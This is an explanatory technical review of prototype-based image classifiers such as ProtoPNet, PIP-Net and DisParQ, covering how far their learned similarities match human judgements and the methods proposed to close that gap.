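Whether a strange match should make someone doubt a prediction depends on how much more often strange matches occur when the model is wrong. Suppose again that a model is right about 800 of 1,000 cases. If people notice strange matches in 5% of the right predictions and 50% of the wrong ones, they will notice them in 40 right predictions and 100 wrong ones. Since 71% of those predictions are wrong, a strange match would be a good reason for doubt. If people notice strange matches in 60% of both, 80% of those predictions will be right, which is the same as the model's overall accuracy, so noticing a strange match won't help them identify wrong predictions.

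Current models seem closer to the second case. Davoodi and colleagues' participants rejected about 60% of ProtoPNet's matches. The researchers had trained every model to at least 70% accuracy on birds, so many of the rejected matches must have belonged to correct predictions. In HIVE, people rejected 46.4% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions and 26.8% of its right ones, so a rejection was only a weak sign that a prediction was wrong.

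A strange match is always a good reason to trust the explanation less. If the model matches a prototype of a beak to a tail, nobody should conclude that the bird's beak identifies the species. This matters most when someone wants to use the explanation for more than the prediction itself, such as a developer checking whether the model relies on the background. A large similarity gap makes the explanation nearly useless for such purposes, however accurate the model is.

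Trust in the prediction should depend first on how accurate the model has been on similar cases. If a hospital has tested a model thoroughly on its own patients, one odd match is weak evidence against a particular result. If nobody has tested it on such cases, the user has little other evidence, so an odd match deserves more weight. It also deserves more weight when the new image looks different from every prototype, as with the red obstacles on the track, because past accuracy is then a poor guide to the present case.

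Some mismatches are more informative than others. A prototype that shows the wrong part of a bird may still help to identify the species, as the car prototypes did. But if the strongest prototypes come from several classes, the model's evidence is divided, and the user can see this without judging any similarity. Participant 3's complaint about prototypes from completely different ages may be an example. However, Nicolson and colleagues deliberately let prototypes count towards several ages, so the pattern might have been normal for their model. Users would need to know how often such a pattern accompanies an error, which a developer could measure on test images before anyone relies on the explanations.

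## Training models whose similarities agree better with people's

If people reject most of a model's matches, one remedy is to change the model. Researchers have changed the training objective, let users correct the prototypes, changed how explanations present the prototypes, and started from networks trained without class labels. An automatic score such as purity can rise without people finding the matches any better, so it matters whether a study also asked people to judge the new matches.

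### Two views of one photograph

PIP-Net's designers blamed the similarity gap on training that controls prototypes only at the class level. Their model therefore starts learning its prototypes before it sees any labels. The network is trained to find the same prototypes at the same places in two altered versions of each training photograph. *PIP-Net* argues that this brings human perception into the training, provided that people would still consider the two versions similar.

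A prototype in PIP-Net isn't a vector to which the network measures a distance. At each position in the image, the backbone produces one number for every possible prototype, and a softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1. The alignment loss for one position multiplies the shares from the two versions, prototype by prototype, and adds up the products:

alignment loss = −log(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …)

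Here a₁ and b₁ are the shares of the first prototype in the two versions. Suppose there are only two prototypes, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in one version. If the other version has shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If the other version has 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. If both versions have 0.5 and 0.5, they agree perfectly but the loss is still 0.69, so training also pushes each patch towards a single prototype.

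The network could reduce this loss to zero by assigning every patch of every photograph to the same prototype. A second term prevents this by penalising any prototype that appears in none of the photographs in a training batch. It adds up a prototype's scores over the batch, applies the tanh function, which levels off at 1, and takes minus the logarithm. A total of 0.05 gives a penalty of about 3.0, a total of 1 gives 0.27, and a total of 5 gives almost zero. The penalty therefore barely changes when a common prototype, such as sky, appears even more often.

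After ten rounds through the photographs, training continues for 60 more with the species labels added and both terms still in place.

The alignment loss compares a photograph only with an altered copy of itself, so the beaks of two different gulls will share a prototype only if the backbone tends to represent them alike. The alterations determine which differences the network becomes insensitive to. If they change the colours, training favours prototypes that are insensitive to colour, even though colour may matter to a birdwatcher.

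### A short scoring sheet that can come out empty

PIP-Net uses each prototype's highest share anywhere in the image as its presence score. To score a class, it multiplies each presence score by the prototype's weight for that class and adds up the results. No weight can be negative, and more than 99% of them end up at zero. If three prototypes have presence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and weights of 5, 3 and 2 for a species, the species gets 4.5 + 2.4 + 0.2 = 7.1 points.

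To get so many zeros, PIP-Net replaces each class total s with log(s² + 1) during training. *PIP Net* explains why with an example of three classes whose totals are 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. An ordinary softmax already gives the second class a probability of 98.3%, so removing useless weights from the other two classes barely reduces the training loss. With the replacement, the probability is about 85%, so lowering the other totals still reduces the loss noticeably.

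An image that contains none of the prototypes gets a score near zero for every class, and the model can then abstain. When the researchers set the thresholds so that a model trained on cats and dogs accepted 95% of pet photographs, it also accepted 12.9% of bird photographs and 0.9% of car photographs. Baniecki and Biecek's medical versions accepted most bird photographs, so the ability to abstain on unfamiliar images depends on the data and the training.

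| Model on CUB | Accuracy | Prototypes | Purity before training on labels | Purity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ResNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | – | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet | 82.0% | 731 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 495 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

A prediction by the ConvNeXt version involves about ten prototypes, few enough for a person to read, and four of them are for the predicted species.

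PIP-Net's purity was double ProtoPNet's, but much of the gain came from ConvNeXt, a newer backbone. With a ResNet, purity rose only from 0.46 to 0.65. PIP-Net also divides the image into a finer grid, with 26 or 28 cells on a side instead of 7, which should help each prototype match a single part.

Training on labels raised purity scores by more than 0.3 with both backbones, which doesn't fit the simple account that labels pull unlike parts together. All birds share a body plan, so species labels may reward a network for attending to particular parts, as long as the alignment loss stops it from merging them.

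*PIP-Net* treats the high purity as evidence that the model closes the gap between latent space and what people see. But purity depends on the names of parts, so testing this claim requires ratings from people. Two later studies, described below, asked people about PIP-Net's prototypes.

### Fractures and coloured patches

Elhadri and colleagues show two medical uses of PIP-Net. In ankle X-rays, it learned prototypes that correspond to signs doctors use. One showed a Weber B fracture, a type in the standard classification of ankle fractures, and another showed the bony bump on the inside of the ankle. A prototype for healthy ankles showed a region where fractures often occur, which a doctor would check before ruling one out.

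From photographs of skin lesions, PIP-Net learned some relevant prototypes for benign and malignant lesions, but also prototypes of coloured patches that appeared only in the images of benign lesions. A model that relies on these patches could classify a melanoma as benign because there is a patch in the photograph.

People would probably agree that the coloured patches look alike, so the similarity gap for this prototype may be close to zero. Agreement about similarity doesn't make a feature medically relevant, but it makes the problem easy to find, because anyone who sees a row of these patches can tell that the model isn't using the skin. In Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment, by contrast, the explanation showed people no sign of a problem.

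### Letting users forbid a prototype

Someone who notices such a prototype needs a way to remove it. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bird dataset in which every Crested Auklet photograph contains a small blue square. ProtoPNet learns the square as a prototype and misclassifies auklets without the square and other birds with it.

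The ProtoPDebug method shows the user each prototype along with the training photographs that activate it most. If the user flags a match as misleading, the software cuts out the box that contains 95% of the activation and adds it to a list of forbidden patches, either for one class or for all of them. Forbidding a patch for only one class is useful because snow, for example, may be a misleading clue to wolves but a fair one to winter scenes. The user can also put good matches on a list of valid patches.

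The software then retrains the network with two extra terms:

- The forgetting loss takes the highest similarity score between any of a class's prototypes and any of its forbidden patches, and averages this over the classes.
- The remembering loss takes the lowest similarity score between any of a class's prototypes and any of its valid patches, averages this over the classes and puts a minus sign in front.

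If one auklet prototype has a similarity of 4.0 to the forbidden square and another has 0.4, the class contributes the larger value, 4.0, to the forgetting loss. Training reduces this loss by moving the first prototype and the square apart in latent space. The user then inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until none look misleading.

The older approach was to mark the irrelevant pixels in each training image. Forbidding a patch takes less work because the ban applies to every image. Bontempelli and colleagues report that ProtoPDebug outperformed earlier debugging methods with a fraction of the annotation effort. This is evidence that users can remove misleading clues from a model, but it doesn't show whether the model's remaining matches look right to people.

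ProtoPDebug also depends on the model's own measure of similarity. It pushes prototypes away from the latent vector of the forbidden square, assuming that other blue squares have similar vectors. In a model with a large similarity gap, a square that looks the same to a person could have a different vector and become a new prototype. The repeated inspections are a sensible precaution against this.

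The remembering loss could even make the model's similarities agree less with people's. As written, it takes the lowest score over all pairs of prototypes and valid patches. If a user approves a patch of beak and a patch of wing for the same species, the lowest score may well be between the beak prototype and the wing patch, and training would pull those two together. The size of this effect depends on the term's weight, which the researchers can set.

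### When useful features are not the ones people prefer

Inspecting every prototype after each round of training takes time. R3, a method by Li and colleagues, replaces some of this work with a reward model, a second network trained on people's feedback to predict how much they would like a prototype. According to Elhadri and colleagues, R3 uses these predictions to re-weight, re-select and retrain prototypes. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, add that the reward can be part of the training loss and guide the search for replacement prototypes.

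A reward model can learn from a limited amount of human feedback and then rate thousands of prototypes. But training optimizes the predicted rating, so a network may learn prototypes that the reward model rates highly and people don't. Detecting this requires new ratings from people.

Elhadri and colleagues, citing Li and colleagues, also warn that people's feedback can make a model less accurate if the features it has learned don't match human intuition. For example, a faint texture in the wing might distinguish two species even though most people can't see it. They would rate its prototype as meaningless, but removing that prototype would make the model worse at telling the species apart.

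Proto-RSet, a method by Donnelly and colleagues, tests whether a model can do without a prototype before the prototype is removed. It keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and considers only the weights in the final sum. Many sets of weights give almost the same error on the training data. Near the best set, the error rises roughly as a quadratic function of the changes in the weights, so the acceptable sets fill an ellipsoid. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, so the software checks whether the ellipsoid contains a set in which that weight is zero.

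For example, suppose two prototypes each have a weight of 1, and changing the weights by a and b raises the error by a² + 1.8ab + b². Setting only the first weight to zero raises the error by 1. Raising the second weight to 1.9 at the same time reduces that increase to 0.19. A user who tolerates an increase of 0.2 can therefore remove the first prototype, but if the limit is 0.1, the software reports that the model needs it.

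In tests, Donnelly and colleagues removed up to 100 random prototypes from models for birds, cars and dogs, using six backbones. The models kept their accuracy on test photographs throughout. Computing a set of acceptable models took less than 20 minutes, and users can then apply their feedback almost instantly, whereas ProtoPDebug has to retrain the network each time.

In one case, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different. The user gets an equally accurate model with different explanations for its answers. Proto-RSet keeps the backbone fixed, so it doesn't change what the model treats as similar. It can remove a prototype with strange matches, but it can't improve the remaining prototypes' matches.

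### Splitting a prototype to suit one person

Elhadri and colleagues point out that ProtoPDebug and R3 both need unambiguous prototypes. If a prototype covers both the sun and dogs, a user can't forbid or approve one without doing the same to the other, so the natural fix is to split the prototype.

Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, do this with YoursProtoP, which builds on PIP-Net. YoursProtoP first looks for prototypes whose strongest patches form at least two tight, well-separated groups in latent space. The user then labels each patch of such a prototype as concept A, concept B or something else.

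YoursProtoP then copies the prototype, including its weights, and trains only the original and the copy. The loss is −log(p), where p is the original's share in patches of concept A and the copy's share in patches of concept B. The softmax makes the shares in each patch sum to 1, so one can grow only if others shrink. If the prototype had a share of 0.9 in a patch of concept A, the original and the copy start with about 0.47 each, and the loss is 0.75. When the original's share reaches 0.95, the copy's is at most 0.05 and the loss is 0.05. Another term keeps both shares low in patches that belong to other prototypes, but it ignores shares below about 0.095.

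Michalski and colleagues recruited 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets. Each person saw the ten prototypes that the software rated most inconsistent, said whether they agreed with the rating, and labelled the patches. They then judged the prototypes that resulted from their own labels.

| Photographs | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Split prototypes judged more consistent | Agreement between people's labels |
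|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The task took six to ten minutes on average, which is short enough to be practical.

These are direct human judgements, but the design favoured the method. People assessed the result of their own work and knew which version was new. No group judged a sham split, such as a random division of the patches, so we can't tell how much of the approval came from an expectation of improvement. The 91.7% is also weak evidence about PIP-Net as a whole, because the ten prototypes were chosen as the worst of several hundred.

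The same caution applies to the automatic scores. When the software split ten bird prototypes without human help, their purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The researchers list the 0.90 beside the average purity of other models, although it covers only the split prototypes. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, so repairing a whole model might lower its accuracy even though ten splits did not.

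For cats and dogs, two people gave a patch the same label only half the time. Michalski and colleagues suspect that these prototypes contained more than two concepts, which would make any division into two arbitrary. People may also have compared the patches in different respects, with one person separating ears from noses and another separating cats from dogs. A personal model can accommodate both, but it is less clear what to do in a hospital, where several doctors may have to read the same explanation.

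### Showing several patches, or separating colour

Explanations can also become clearer without new feedback. *This Looks Like Those* introduces ProtoConcepts, a method that represents each prototype by several training patches instead of one. Someone who sees only a patch of a red crown can't tell whether the colour, the shape or the part matters. If the other patches show a red breast and a red wing, they can infer that it's probably the colour.

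Showing several patches can also expose a bad prototype. A row of suns and dogs shows that the prototype covers both, which a person who saw only a sun would not suspect. If the patches have no property common to all of them, like Goodman's three discs, the row would at least show that.

This depends on which patches the software shows, because the strongest matches are likely to look more uniform than those a user sees in practice. *PIP Net* partly addresses this problem with PartImageNet, a collection of 158 varied classes with labelled parts. It calculated purity on that collection from every patch in which a prototype had a presence score above 0.5, and the average was still 92%.

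Elhadri and colleagues compare ProtoPool's explanations for a Brown Thrasher with and without ProtoConcepts. The extra patches made the visual pattern clearer, but the user still had to work out what the pattern was.

LucidPPN reduces this guesswork by separating colour from shape and texture when it learns prototypes, so its explanations can show how colour contributed to a match. This would have helped with the prototype of red, webbed feet, where Nauta and colleagues had to alter photographs to estimate the role of hue. But LucidPPN doesn't separate shape from texture, so a match that doesn't depend on colour is as hard to interpret as before.

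### Starting from a network trained without labels

A foundation model is a large network trained on a broad collection of data and reused for many tasks. Some image foundation models, such as DINOv2, learn without class labels. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) builds prototypes on DINOv2 without changing its weights.

DisParQ has 1,024 prototypes, called concepts. For each image, it selects the 16 that fit best overall and assigns every location to exactly one of them, dividing the image into regions such as head, wing and tail. Since a dog's nose and a cat's nose may belong to the same concept, DisParQ also records an attribute, a code for how the nose in a given image differs from the concept's reference vector. A small decoder network is trained to reproduce DINOv2's description of the whole image from the concepts, their locations and their attributes. This training uses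 no labels; they are used only afterwards, to train a simple classifier that predicts the class from the decoder's output.

This reduces accuracy only slightly. DisParQ reached 83.2% on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2 itself, and 89.4% on CUB, compared with 90.4%.

Pardyl and colleagues then surveyed 120 people, 40 for each of three versions of the questionnaire. Each version contained a different set of prototypes from DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM, a method that finds concepts with the help of language. The researchers hid which method each prototype came from. They picked test images at random and drew each prototype from the four that were most important to the image's prediction.

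In each of 21 questions, people saw the patches of one prototype and rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the patches showed the same visual feature. DisParQ got the highest ratings overall, significantly above both other methods. Its lead was largest for birds. For cars it was significantly ahead only of CFM, and on PartImageNet, the most varied of the three datasets, people gave all three methods similarly low ratings.

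In another 21 questions, people saw a prototype's patches beside a new image with four marked regions. They picked the region they thought matched the prototype, or "None of the above". The correct answer was the region that the model had matched.

| Method | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| PIP-Net | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% | 60.1% |
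| CFM | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% | 51.5% |

Guessing among the four regions would give 25%. This test is one of the better measures of the similarity gap, because people have to predict a match from what they see, without scores or class numbers. Even with DisParQ, people and the model disagreed almost a third of the time. With PIP-Net they disagreed 40% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its prototypes close the gap. The two models did about equally well on birds in this test, although that was where DisParQ had its largest lead in the ratings.

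Picking the best of four regions is easier than judging whether a match is good. A person can rule out three regions and choose the fourth without finding it very similar to the prototype. This may be why people found the right region 69% of the time on PartImageNet even though they rated DisParQ's concepts there low. Pardyl and colleagues suggest that consistency is harder to judge in such a varied collection. A concept covering the heads of fish, birds and dogs may also look inconsistent even to someone who understands it.

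The survey also covered few prototypes. Pardyl and colleagues trained a separate DisParQ model for each dataset, with its own 1,024 concepts, but people rated the consistency of only seven concepts from each model. The significance tests show that the results would probably hold for other people, but they are weaker evidence that the results would hold for other prototypes.

Pardyl and colleagues also used automatic tests to measure how training on labels affects foreground purity, a related score for how cleanly prototypes cover single parts. On PartImageNet, adding a label-trained classifier lowered purity from 68.5% to 59.3% for PIP-Net and from 82.1% to 71.7% for ProtoQuant, another recent prototype model, though both models became more accurate. But on birds, PIP-Net's purity rose from 37.3% to 47.0%, as it had in the original paper. Labels may therefore do more harm when the classes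 have few parts in common, though two models are weak evidence for a general rule. Together with the medical students' preference for ProtoSSL, which also learned its prototypes without labels, these results make label-free training the most promising approach so far.

### What agreement can hide

DisParQ's concepts are easier to recognise than older prototypes, but the model also uses an attribute attached to each concept. Identifying one of 1,024 concepts takes ten bits, while the attribute takes 96 (16 codes with 64 possible values each). When Pardyl and colleagues removed the attributes, accuracy on PartImageNet fell by 12.2 percentage points. They also found that a concept's attributes tend to group by class. Saying that the model recognised a dog by its nose therefore leaves out part of the reason, which is the kind of nose. The researchers can display examples of an attribute, but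 they surveyed people only about concepts, so we don't know whether the attributes make sense to people.

DisParQ also gives up the simple sum that made ProtoPNet's explanations exact, because its decoder mixes all the concepts before passing them to the classifier. To find out how much a concept mattered, the researchers delete it, run the decoder again and record how far the predicted class's score falls. This is a reasonable estimate, but the falls for the different concepts needn't add up to that score, whereas the points on ProtoPNet's scoring sheet do.

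In *COMiX*, Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025) prioritise faithfulness. They use a B-cos network, whose calculation for each image reduces to a single matrix, so they can compute exactly how much each pixel contributed to each feature. Their method first guesses the class and selects the features most informative about it. It then finds the training images with the closest value for each feature and predicts the class by a majority vote of their labels. If a feature has a value of 3.1 in the new image, training images with values of 3.0 and 3.2 might get a vote, and the explanation shows the regions responsible for those values in all three images.

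Those images did decide the answer. But two images can have the same value for completely different visual reasons, and Sivaprasad and colleagues deliberately don't force the network to learn features that people understand. They rely on earlier findings that B-cos networks tend to learn such features anyway. If people can't understand a feature, the user has an accurate report of the calculation but can't interpret it.

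Elhadri and colleagues discuss having a vision-language model, which can describe pictures, write a sentence for each match, such as "this is a bird's head with orange and blue colouring". The sentence would be easy to read, but it would come from a second model and could mention colour when the classifier had matched the patch for its texture. Altering the photograph, as Nauta and colleagues did, is slower, but it tests the classifier itself.

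User feedback carries a similar risk. Bontempelli and colleagues correctly point out that a misleading clue can affect ProtoPNet's answer only through the prototypes, but a prototype's vector can depend on most of the photograph. After a user has forbidden the blue square, a prototype that appears to show an auklet's head could still respond partly to the square beside it. The explanation would then look better but be more misleading. One could check for this by pasting the square into photographs of other birds and seeing whether the auklet score rises.

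If training brings patches that look alike close together in latent space, it changes the model's calculation, so the explanation becomes easier to read and stays faithful. A method that only filters out prototypes people dislike may change just the presentation, leaving the model to use the same features while it displays more acceptable prototypes. A developer looking for shortcuts should therefore inspect the prototypes before anyone edits them, since users could forbid the blue square only because the model had displayed it.
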